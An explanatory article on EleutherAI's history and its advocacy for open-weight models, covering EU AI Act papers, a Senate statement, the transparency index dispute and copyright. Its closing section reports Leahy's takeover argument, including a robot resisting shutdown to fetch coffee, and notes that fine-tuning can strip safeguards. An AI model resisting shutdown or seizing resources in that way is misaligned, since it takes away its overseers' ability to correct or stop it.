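# EleutherAI's policy advocacy for open AI models since it became a nonprofit in 2023

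## How EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute in the United States that studies large language models, AI systems that learn from large collections of text to write text of their own. It publishes its models, datasets and code for anyone to use. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord and incorporated in early 2023. Since then, it has told lawmakers and regulators in the United States and the European Union that independent research depends on openly released models, and that restricting them would do more harm than good. Some of these arguments came from the institute itself, and others came from staff in their own names or from coalitions it joined.

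### The volunteer years

In mid-2020 OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. The largest comparable model that anyone could download had 1.5 billion. Researchers could study GPT-3 only if OpenAI gave them access, and Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set out to build an equivalent in the open. Leahy had free use of Google's AI chips through a research programme. EleutherAI recalled in a retrospective a year later that the founders had not expected to get very far. They first called their server LibreAI, then soon renamed it after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

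OpenAI had not published the text on which it trained GPT-3, so the volunteers compiled their own collection of about 800 gigabytes, named it the Pile, and released it at the turn of 2021. A day later they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. CoreWeave would supply the processors for a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", make a compressed version that costs less to run, and publish the result. Neither paid the other. Stella Biderman, who announced the deal to the server's members, wrote that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

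In March 2021, the group released GPT-Neo in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It followed with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that June and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote in *EleutherAI* that each was the largest English model of its type the public could download when it was released.

EleutherAI's founders had to respond early to critics who objected on safety grounds to a public replica of GPT-3. Leahy told VentureBeat around the start of 2021 that convincing machine-made text would get cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that the group could do the most good by letting academics with small budgets study the technology. EleutherAI's 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?* claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened the moment OpenAI published its paper, because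 the paper showed that the method worked and that anyone with enough money could repeat it. The figure is rhetorical and not based on a calculation. The essay's other main argument was that some safety research requires access to the model itself. Because the world had already lived with GPT-3 for a year without catastrophe, the group thought models of that size were safe to use for this research.

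The same essay set a limit that people on both sides of the later dispute could quote. It said that EleutherAI would withhold a model of truly unprecedented size, since nobody could know what such a system might do. EleutherAI's case for release therefore applied to particular models at a particular time, and it rested on what other developers had already made possible.

### What "open" means

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, software feeds the model text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run, inspect and change the model.

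The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. When the volunteers released GPT-Neo, they included a notebook that let users fine-tune it on their own data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle medical notes better. Fine-tuning can also remove a safeguard that the developer built in, and much of the later argument about open models depends on that fact.

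GPT-3 was a closed model, which users could reach only through OpenAI's service. A company can let customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI does with GPT-5, but it keeps the weights on its own machines and can cut a customer off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Researchers usually ask for slightly more than the weights. Under the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), the developer must also provide the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it.

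An open-source model in the strict sense comes with its weights, training data and code, so that other people can reproduce it. Many models that newspapers call open-source fall short of this. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). GPT-NeoX-20B meets the strict definition. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) released the weights under a permissive licence, along with the code for training and evaluation, and they had trained the model on the Pile, which was already public.

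The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses a looser sense. It accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the complete training data, a compromise still in dispute in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). The data matter a good deal to EleutherAI. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman pointed out that anyone can search the text EleutherAI's models were trained on to check whether it includes their own writing, or whether a model is inventing something or drawing on what it learned. Neither check is possible with the weights alone.

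The group went a step beyond GPT-NeoX-20B with Pythia, a family of models first released in December 2022. Its researchers trained the models on the same data in the same order and published checkpoints, copies saved partway through training, so that others could study how behaviours such as memorising text develop. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supplied the computing power, according to *Pythia* (2023). EleutherAI soon told lawmakers that only an open developer could offer such checkpoints.

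Regulators also care that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk.

### Why the volunteers incorporated

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, the volunteers' greatest success, EleutherAI went through what its account of 2022 called an "identity crisis", and members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Leaders left for paid jobs. Gao went to OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J. Leahy and Black started Conjecture, a company for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leahy left partly because he thought people would not do boring work without pay. Phang and colleagues, who were also members, reported a similar problem, that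 people joined projects enthusiastically and then delivered late or not at all.

Biderman came to agree with Leahy. EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. She had offers from companies that build language models but thought it would be wrong to stop working on open-source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit institute. Stability AI gave what EleutherAI called "critical support" while she rebuilt the group's activity.

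EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers needed hands-on access to them and nobody else was providing it. That reason faded during 2022. In February, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By December it was tied with two others for sixth place, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. Now that others were releasing models, EleutherAI's members felt free to do the research they had wanted the models for, on alignment, how models learn, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Eric Hallahan, one of the group's researchers, explained at the time that EleutherAI would still train a model when a research question called for one, but saw no point in remaking what already existed.

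This shift gave the group a new stake in policy. Because it now mostly studied other developers' models, it needed those developers to keep releasing them, as well as permission for its own work.

In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was forming a nonprofit research institute. Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment and Shivanshu Purohit head of engineering. The board of directors was to include Leahy and Colin Raffel, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Leahy and Black gave up their roles as organisers, and Leahy was soon campaigning for a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. According to the announcement, more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time, but it did not make clear whether the institute paid all of them. A year later the institute had 15 employees. The US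 tax authorities recognised it as a charity in November 2023, according to Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile in a directory of nonprofits.

### Donors and independence

Biderman announced the institute on Reddit, where she posts as StellaAthena, and thanked six donors: Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs, Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Several had a commercial interest in open models. Stability AI built them, Hugging Face runs the site where most people download them, and CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the processors that customers use to run them.

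Almost immediately, Analytics India Magazine's *Is EleutherAI Closely Following OpenAI's Route?* compared the group to OpenAI, which had also begun as a nonprofit and then created a capped-profit company for its investors. EleutherAI's backers were commercial ventures, and the magazine wrote that only time would tell whether they would affect its goals. Purohit told The NonProfit Times in March 2023 that being a nonprofit suited EleutherAI's image better than being a company would. The nonprofit status was supposed to protect the group from commercial pressure, but he said it had also made it possible to accept money from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

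Biderman gave her fullest reply in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Foundations kept asking her how they could know that EleutherAI would not "pull an OpenAI". She had already turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million, more than thirty times the annual budget, if the institute gave up its charitable status. She argued that the public needs experts who build and study AI "but who don't have a vested financial interest in its commercial success". Her employees could triple or quadruple their pay by moving to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and some had left to do so.

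That is good evidence about the institute's own motives. The 2024 tax filing, whose data Siviq republishes, is more useful for judging the donors' influence. The institute took in $2.8 million that year, up from just under $2 million in 2023. Large contributors gave at least $4.2 million of the $4.8 million it raised over the two years, and the public version of the filing withholds their names. The board's three voting members were Biderman, Raffel and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. Leahy was no longer a voting member. Mostaque resigned as Stability AI's chief executive in March 2024, as PYMNTS's *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for 'Transparent' AI Governance* reported. So for at least part of 2024, a year in which Washington was deciding what to do about open-weight models, the founder of a company known for such models held one of three votes. The institute has a conflict-of-interest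 policy, under which directors fill in a questionnaire each year and must abstain where they have a conflict. It publishes neither the policy nor its financial statements, though it publishes almost everything else.

Other funders have different interests. By 2025 they included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on research into the risks of AI, and Omidyar Network, which in 2024 had taken a stake in Anthropic, a developer of closed models. No public record shows a donor dictating a position to EleutherAI, and its founders were arguing for release before most of this money arrived, which makes it less likely that donors bought their views. But the donations may have sustained a group whose views already suited some of its funders. That kind of influence is hard to rule out and would not show up on a conflict-of-interest form.

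### Mission, size and policy staff

In the mission statement on its website, EleutherAI calls large AI models "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and says that decisions about their future should not rest with the employees of a few companies that develop them for profit. The institute therefore aims to advance research on the interpretability and alignment of open-source foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses), to keep the ability to study such models from being limited to a few companies, and to educate people about the technology's capabilities and risks. It sees the danger as a reason to give more outsiders access, while many people who share its fear of advanced AI would restrict access.

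As of December 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Biderman still runs it, but Huebner and Purohit no longer appear among its staff. EleutherAI divides its work into open-source AI, science and safety. Its open-source work includes the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, and maintaining the software used to train GPT-NeoX-20B. Its safety researchers study failures such as deception and try to give open-weight models safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times, though that figure doesn't measure how many people use them or for what.

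EleutherAI also funds other people's research, and reports in *Building the Global Research Community* that it has distributed more than $1 million to community projects. Each year it runs the Summer of Open AI Research, five weeks of online mentoring for people with little research experience. It founded the EvalEval Coalition, which works on better ways of testing AI systems, with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. It also runs an accelerator with the safety organisation FAR.AI for research on making open-weight models safer during their initial training.

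Policy is a small part of the institute's work. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists one person under that heading, Aviya Skowron, the head of policy and ethics. Skowron's biography for the 2024 conference All Things Open mentions work on EU and US regulation, advice to developers and policymakers, and an affiliation with a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory. In its tax filing for 2024, the institute reported no lobbying. US tax law defines lobbying as attempting to influence legislation, so a charity can answer a federal agency's request for comments without reporting it as lobbying.

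## 2023: the first submissions, to the EU and the US Senate

In June 2023, a few months after EleutherAI became a nonprofit, the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Parliament's version placed duties on every developer of foundation models, whatever the model's size. Parliament still had to settle the final text with the European Commission, which had proposed the law, and the Council, which represents the member governments. On 26 July, EleutherAI published a short statement of its own and, with five other organisations, a sixteen-page position paper for the negotiators.

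### The joint paper on the EU draft

In its statement, EleutherAI welcomed much of the draft, including the emphasis on transparency and documentation and the requirement to assess whether training data are suitable. It objected that Parliament had not distinguished between companies such as OpenAI and Google, nonprofit research groups, and hobbyists who fine-tune a model in their spare time.

EleutherAI wrote the paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION (a German nonprofit that publishes training data for image models) and Open Future (a European think tank). Hugging Face was one of EleutherAI's donors, and its business, like GitHub's, depends on people sharing code and models. The six organizations conceded that openness alone does not guarantee good results and that AI needs regulation, with oversight and clear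 liability.

They complained that the draft did not fit the way open developers work. Parliament had used the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, to exempt open-source components that nobody sells and to clarify that uploading a component to a public repository does not count as putting it on the market. But the last sentence of Article 2(5e) appeared to exclude foundation models from that exemption.

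Open foundation models therefore seemed to fall under Article 28b, and the signatories thought a volunteer project could not satisfy it. The biggest obstacle was the required quality management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. Developers would also have had to log the energy used by rented machines and keep documentation for ten years. The signatories asked who would keep it in a group that was not a legal entity, as was the case with EleutherAI for nearly three years.

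Two of their five recommendations concerned the Act's scope. They wanted it to define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explaining, and to state that collaborating on open-source components and publishing them does not bring developers under the Act. They also asked that the planned AI Office, a new EU body, work with the open-source community, and that the research exemption allow limited testing in real-world conditions. They thought Parliament's wording discouraged even a public demonstration of a research model.

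Their most detailed proposal split the duties on foundation models into two tiers. Any model in service or on the market would need transparency, data governance, technical documentation and a risk assessment. The heavier duties, such as the quality management system, would apply only to models that developers supply commercially or that pass a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. The think tank Open Future stressed in its announcement, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), that the group was not asking for a full exemption for open foundation models.

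That is true of the tiers alone, but combined with the request about repositories, the proposal comes close to exempting a group like EleutherAI, which uploads weights to Hugging Face's site and neither sells them nor runs a service. If a model counts as a component, and uploading a component does not count as supplying it, even the lighter tier applies to nobody until a company puts the model to use. There is a case for this, since the company that deploys a model knows what it is for. But that company would then have to assess the risks of a model it had not trained, when nobody could recall the weights.

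### The Pythia example

In its own statement, EleutherAI made a bolder claim about its Pythia models. It wrote that under Parliament's text, more than 5,000 variants and checkpoints would each count as a separate model and need the same documentation, testing and reporting as a commercial product. It concluded that it could not do such a project again.

Pythia was a good example because EleutherAI had published 154 checkpoints for each model. By its count, the 12-billion-parameter version alone had more checkpoints than everyone else had released for all models of that size or larger. The total is harder to follow, because eight model sizes, each trained on two datasets with 154 checkpoints apiece, make only 2,464. The rest must be other variations, which EleutherAI did not list.

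Parliament's definition determines whether each checkpoint would have counted as a model. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) gives the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output" that people could adapt to many tasks. Parliament set no minimum size. A checkpoint from late in training meets the definition about as well as the finished model. One from the first moments of training has been trained on little data and can hardly write a sentence, so it is hard to see how anyone could adapt it to many tasks.

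EleutherAI also cited no clause that required a separate set of documents for every checkpoint. Checkpoints of the same model share their architecture, training data and hardware, so one file could cover most of what Parliament wanted to know, though test results would differ. The joint paper's signatories were more cautious. They called checkpoints "models in themselves" but wrote only that the draft introduced ambiguity and appeared to exclude foundation models from the exemption. The 5,000 sets of paperwork were the worst case under an unclear text, but EleutherAI presented them as a clear requirement.

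Others read the draft broadly too. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the draft could apply to models as trivial as EleutherAI's GPT-J, and warned that fine-tuning an existing model might count as making a new one. Its writer worried about risks from advanced AI and expected a backlash against clumsy rules, but disclaimed any expertise in the law. An unclear text can do damage by itself, since a small institute can't easily afford to find out from a regulator which reading is right.

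EleutherAI added that it could not meet some of the requirements, because it rents its processors and cloud companies treat some details of their energy use as proprietary. A test at Stanford University suggests that this claim was partly overstated. The day after Parliament adopted the draft by 499 votes to 28, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published scores for ten developers in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They gave up to four points for each of the 12 requirements, out of 22, that they could check from public information. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX came second with 29 points out of 48, behind BLOOM, a multilingual model from the open BigScience project, which scored 36, according to The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*.

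EleutherAI received 19 of 20 points on the requirements for data and computing, including energy, although it had trained the model on CoreWeave's machines. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers could feasibly comply. But they had left out some of the most demanding requirements because outsiders could not judge compliance, and they warned that their scores understated the difficulty of meeting all 22 requirements. They also assumed that the threat of fines would make companies change their conduct, but that threat does not help a volunteer group with no staff to assign to the work.

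### Open models in the final Act

The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, the final text's term for foundation models, applied from August 2025. Osborne (2025) explained the exemptions for open developers in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for Linux Foundation Europe. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not draw up technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU, such as EleutherAI, also need not appoint a representative there. Open developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data.

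These exemptions lapse for models with "systemic risk", a category that covers models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osborne cited a count of 25 such models worldwide in early 2025. The Commission can change the threshold. Developers also lose the exemptions if they make money from the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* counts paid technical support as making money, but not dealings between very small firms.

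Much of this resembles what the six organisations had asked for. The final text defines open-source components, includes models among them, and provides that publishing one in an open repository does not in itself count as monetising it. It also reserves the heaviest duties for models above a training-compute threshold that officials can revise. Its documentation rules are more lenient than the signatories had proposed, since they had accepted technical documentation for every model in service. Pythia's training used far less compute than the threshold, and a project like it would face at most the copyright policy and data summary requirements. EleutherAI had published the Pythia data in full.

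The resemblance does not show that the paper influenced the negotiators. Osborne does credit open-source advocates with a later, smaller change to the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. An earlier version had required developers to have an acceptable use policy, but the third draft let them answer that they had none.

In July 2023, EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish every cost and extra step involved. That account would be more useful to lawmakers than the figure of 5,000 because it would give measured costs rather than a forecast.

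### The statement to the Senate

The US Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was inviting experts to a series of AI Insight Forums. Biderman's written statement to him is undated, but *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists it among the contributions to the second forum. That forum met on 24 October 2023, according to *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023), from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. It had 21 guests. VentureBeat's *Over 20 AI leaders including Marc Andreessen will appear at 2nd Senate* (2023) listed Andreessen, an investor, among those expected, along with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

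Biderman began by claiming that open research drives innovation in AI. She told the senators that the key components of every large language model came from researchers who released their work openly, many of them at universities and nonprofits. This is largely right, but it supports publishing methods more than publishing weights. The best-known work she cited, the transformer architecture that underlies ChatGPT, came from Google researchers who described it in a 2017 paper. EleutherAI's founders had themselves argued in 2021 that publishing a method is most of what it takes to spread a capability. Someone who wanted powerful models' weights kept private could accept this part of the statement, provided that companies went back to explaining how they build their models, which some had stopped doing. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, from earlier that year, gave no details of the model's size, hardware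 or training data.

She mainly asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers public computing power, and more AI research through the Department of Energy. She argued that other countries had overtaken the United States in this area. Of the five largest language models that anyone could download, only the smallest came from the US, and the others came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia. No American university had trained a model with 20 billion parameters or more. As an example of public computing, the joint EU paper describes BigScience, in which more than 1,200 researchers took part and trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a state-funded computer in France.

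EleutherAI had a direct stake in public computing. With LAION and the Canadian institute Mila, it held what Biderman called the only major grant for advancing AI on the US government's largest supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had also taught the laboratory's staff to train language models. More public computing would have made EleutherAI less dependent on donors who sell processor time. Schumer told reporters that forum participants wanted at least $32 billion for government initiatives such as NAIRR, according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023). Public computing was the least contentious of Biderman's requests, because it helps researchers whether or not they publish any weights.

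As an example of the harm secrecy does, Biderman described Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google developed in June 2022 and that mathematicians could not use. Google then worked with several academics on Baldur, a system for formal reasoning built on Minerva, and the academics lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI and some partners set out to reproduce Minerva. After Biderman mentioned this at a National Academies workshop, a dozen academics came up to thank her. By the time of the forum, EleutherAI had released its first mathematics models, and researchers at more than a dozen universities had written to say how they hoped to use them.

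This is good evidence that withholding a useful model holds back research. A senator can learn much less from it about a model that could help someone do serious harm, because few people feared a mathematics model in 2022. EleutherAI also took only about sixteen months to release models of the same kind. The delay caused by Google's secrecy was a pure loss in this case, but people who want dangerous models withheld want such a delay so that others have time to prepare.

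Biderman then argued that developers cannot decide in advance which uses of a model are acceptable, because that depends on circumstances they do not know. She said the company deploying the model can judge better if it has full information about the model's limits and biases. She added that the same model sometimes gets different scores on the same test in different papers, and that nobody can resolve these differences without the evaluation code, training data and experimental details.

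The joint EU paper gives a better example of what openness makes possible than any in the Senate statement. Journalists found that Lensa, an app that turns people's photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from a collection LAION had published. A reporter searched the collection and found particular pictures that encouraged the behaviour, which no outsider could have done with a closed system. But openness helped explain the problem only after the app had reached the public.

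### Closed models and their filters

Biderman titled one part of her statement "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". She wrote that the filters on popular commercial models are much better at making a model look safe than at making it safe, and that people get around them easily. She made a similar complaint about software that is supposed to detect AI-written text. Experts knew that it did not work reliably, and OpenAI had already withdrawn its own detector.

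If Biderman was right about the filters, closed models protect the public less than their developers claim, and the safety gap between closed and open models is smaller than it looks. Some gap remains because a company with a closed model can also monitor how customers use it, cut off those who abuse it, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Biderman herself complained that companies regularly suspend researchers who test their models' limits. Those suspensions may well be a misuse of that control, but a developer can't cut anyone off from a model whose weights it has published.

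Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had found the same difference when they scored models against the EU draft. Google's closed model PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on the deployment requirements, and they wrote that open releases make it hard to monitor or control how people use a model. They recommended that the EU consider strengthening its deployment rules. Stronger rules would have added to the burden EleutherAI was trying to reduce.

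Filters are also weaker on an open model, because one person can remove them by fine-tuning and share the result, while the user of a closed model usually has to get around them each time. One of the articles Biderman linked to was about undoing safety training.

Her better argument is that outsiders can find an open model's faults, while companies may hide the faults of a closed one. Finding faults could make later models safer, but the argument does not show that releasing any particular model is safe. Judging that requires asking how much harm the weights would add to what people can already do with closed models and existing technology. Researchers set out to measure this marginal risk in early 2024.

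### The dispute over Stanford's transparency index

Two days after the forum, Biderman discussed transparency again, this time to criticise researchers who wanted more of it. A Stanford group, including several people who had tested the EU draft, had launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index that month. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they had built their main model, the model's properties, and its use after release. The average score was 37. Meta came first with 54 for its open-weight Llama 2, and OpenAI got 48 for GPT-4.

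The reply, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), appeared on EleutherAI's blog on 26 October. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote it with SE Gyges, Biderman and Skowron. It was a signed article by staff and friends of the institute, not a formal submission. The four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. Two of the Stanford authors had also taken part in BigScience, the project that produced BLOOM-Z.

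The critics argued that the Stanford group had measured how well a company documents a commercial service and called this transparency. The index included questions about the market sectors that use a model and how the provider enforces its rules on users. A research group that publishes weights cannot answer them, and the critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for BLOOM-Z. They also found mistakes. For example, the Stanford group had marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned the computers that trained it, although the paper describing the model gave that information.

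Their most effective example was GPT-4, which had received half the available points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made the model. They wrote that it deserved zero from a researcher's point of view. By their count, publishing the weights and the training data earned only 3 of the 100 points. They rescored BLOOM-Z and gave it 85%.

The critics quoted the Stanford group's reply on EleutherAI's blog. The group said that releasing weights earns points on six questions. The critics admitted that an earlier version of their article had missed one of these, on full external access to the model, but replied that OpenAI had earned points for GPT-4 on the other five without releasing anything. The Stanford group also said that it would give points on user privacy to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics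 thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny things that nobody suspected them of doing.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) addressed some of these complaints. Developers now filed their own reports, so that scorers would no longer miss information in an online search. The Stanford group still required developers to state even the obvious, so that anyone could repeat the scoring. It also kept yes-or-no answers, with no "not applicable" option, although several companies had asked for one. In the journal version of the first index, the group conceded that firms with more lawyers and documentation staff were likely to score better. This had been the main practical fear of the critics, who had called the index a "pay-to-win game".

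Even with the scoring the critics disliked, open developers in the first index averaged 53% on the questions about data, labour and computing, compared with 9% for closed developers. This strongly supports EleutherAI's general claim that open developers tell the public more. The critics' own figure of 85% is weaker evidence because people connected with the model produced it.

The two sides also wanted transparency for different purposes. Lambert and his co-authors wanted enough information to reproduce a model and check claims about it, and GPT-4's score is hard to defend by that standard. The Stanford group also wanted the public to learn who uses these models and with what effects. Lawmakers can reasonably want that information, but a developer that gives its weights away would struggle to provide it.

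EleutherAI had made the same objection to Parliament's draft, that lawmakers were applying product rules to research. In both cases, it treated the weights as a research publication. That approach covers only part of what the public needs to know once a company builds a service on the weights.

### Copyright, the Pile and the Common Pile

Biderman told the senators that the most important point in her statement was the need for clarity about copyright and AI training. She wrote that companies that still released their models had begun to hide their training data because disclosing it had become a legal liability, and that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to disclose more but did not dare. She asked that any change in the law recognise that researchers and auditors, as well as companies, need access to training data. She did not say whether developers should have to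 ask authors for permission.

The Stanford index later gave her some support. Between October 2023 and May 2024 the average score rose from 37 to 58, but the score for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. The two editions covered different sets of companies, so the comparison is rough. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the lack of access to legal risk. The German developer Aleph Alpha told them that copyright law required it to delete its training data after use.

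EleutherAI knew about that liability first-hand. Two months before the forum, an anti-piracy group had forced Books3, a collection of books that EleutherAI had included in the Pile, off the internet. In July 2024, journalists at Proof News and Wired found that the Pile also contained the subtitles of more than 170,000 YouTube videos from over 48,000 channels, and that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had used them. Some of the video makers accused the companies and EleutherAI of theft.

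These complaints fit Biderman's account in that EleutherAI had documented its dataset, so anyone could check it. Developers that keep their data secret are much harder to accuse. But the video makers objected that others had used their work without asking, and publishing the dataset does not answer that objection. Clearer law could also have hurt EleutherAI, if a court or Congress had decided that training on such material, or sharing it, requires permission.

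In June 2025 EleutherAI and a large group of collaborators released the first version of the openly licensed Common Pile and trained two language models on it. This work gave authors a better answer than the Senate statement had, and showed that researchers can build and publish a language model without taking text from people who have not agreed to share it. It also weakened any claim that open research must wait for Congress to settle the copyright question.

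The Common Pile helps less with the research that Biderman had described to the senators. She wanted to know what makes a language model more likely to repeat long passages from its training data. Studying this in a commercial model requires the text that the model was trained on, which the Common Pile cannot supply.

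## 2023: the calls for a pause and the answers from EleutherAI's staff

In March 2023, the month EleutherAI announced its institute, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Connor Leahy, whom EleutherAI had just named as a future board member, signed it. In September, about when the pause would have ended, Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, published a long essay against the idea. Both spoke for themselves, and EleutherAI's own requests to lawmakers that year were narrower than either position.

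### What the halt advocates asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first, according to Fortune (2023), which noted that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause.

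The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Researchers could continue making existing systems more interpretable and better aligned, since the signatories did not want to stop AI development in general.

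The pause would not have stopped any of EleutherAI's work, because its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was far weaker than GPT-4. The signatories did not discuss open releases. Their closest request was for watermarking that would help track leaked models. A long pause would have affected EleutherAI indirectly, because it now relied on other developers for many of the models it studied, and those developers could not have trained models more powerful than GPT-4.

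A one-sentence statement released in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Leahy signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which kept developing AI models. The statement proposed no policy, so signing it does not show whether a signatory wanted a pause.

Others soon asked for much more than a six-month pause. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) rejected voluntary commitments by AI companies as insufficient and proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used in AI training, along with an international consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. Both worked for Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, and Miotti also worked for Conjecture, Leahy's company. A cap of this kind has no end date, which matters for Belrose's objections.

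### Leahy's case for stopping

Leahy gave his reasons at length in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He began by observing that people run the planet, and chimpanzees don't, because people are more intelligent. He expected the machines engineers are building to become much more intelligent than people. He argued that more energy, resources and knowledge would help such a machine achieve any goal, so by default it would disempower anyone in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

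Greenberg asked why nobody would simply turn the AI off. Leahy used to answer with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop its owner from reaching the button. By 2023 he preferred the simpler answer that people would not press the button. He said companies' share prices depended on putting these systems everywhere, and hobbyists were running open-source ones on their own machines, where no one else could shut them down.

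His example was AutoGPT, a program that runs GPT-4 in a loop so that the model can set sub-goals, search the web, store notes and choose its next step. When he started it, the example goal was to make as much money as possible. He thought AutoGPT itself was too weak to be dangerous but expected systems of that type to end the world. He also recalled that, years before ChatGPT, someone on his group's Discord server had reported connecting an open-source language model to his computer's command line and said that it was trying to install software.

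Greenberg pointed out the big gap between a program that blackmails people for money and the end of the world. Leahy replied that a thousand copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's, but without a conscience, could probably destroy the world or at least start a world war. He disliked giving more detailed scenarios because listeners find one flaw and dismiss the whole class of arguments. That complaint is fair, but without more detail, his argument that misbehaviour could lead to extinction relies on intuition.

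His remark about hobbyists bears most directly on EleutherAI. Anyone who thinks a model might need recalling has a reason not to publish its weights, whether or not they accept the rest of his argument. Greenberg added that if a tenth of companies left out an off switch, off switches on the others' systems would not solve the problem.

EleutherAI had released model weights under Leahy's leadership, but he denied that he had reversed himself. By his account, the group never held that everyone should release everything. It released particular models for particular reasons, and delayed or withheld some discoveries it thought could be dangerous. This agrees with the limit EleutherAI set in its 2021 essay. But the technology had changed, and by 2023 Leahy thought systems built on GPT-4 were already pointing towards disaster.

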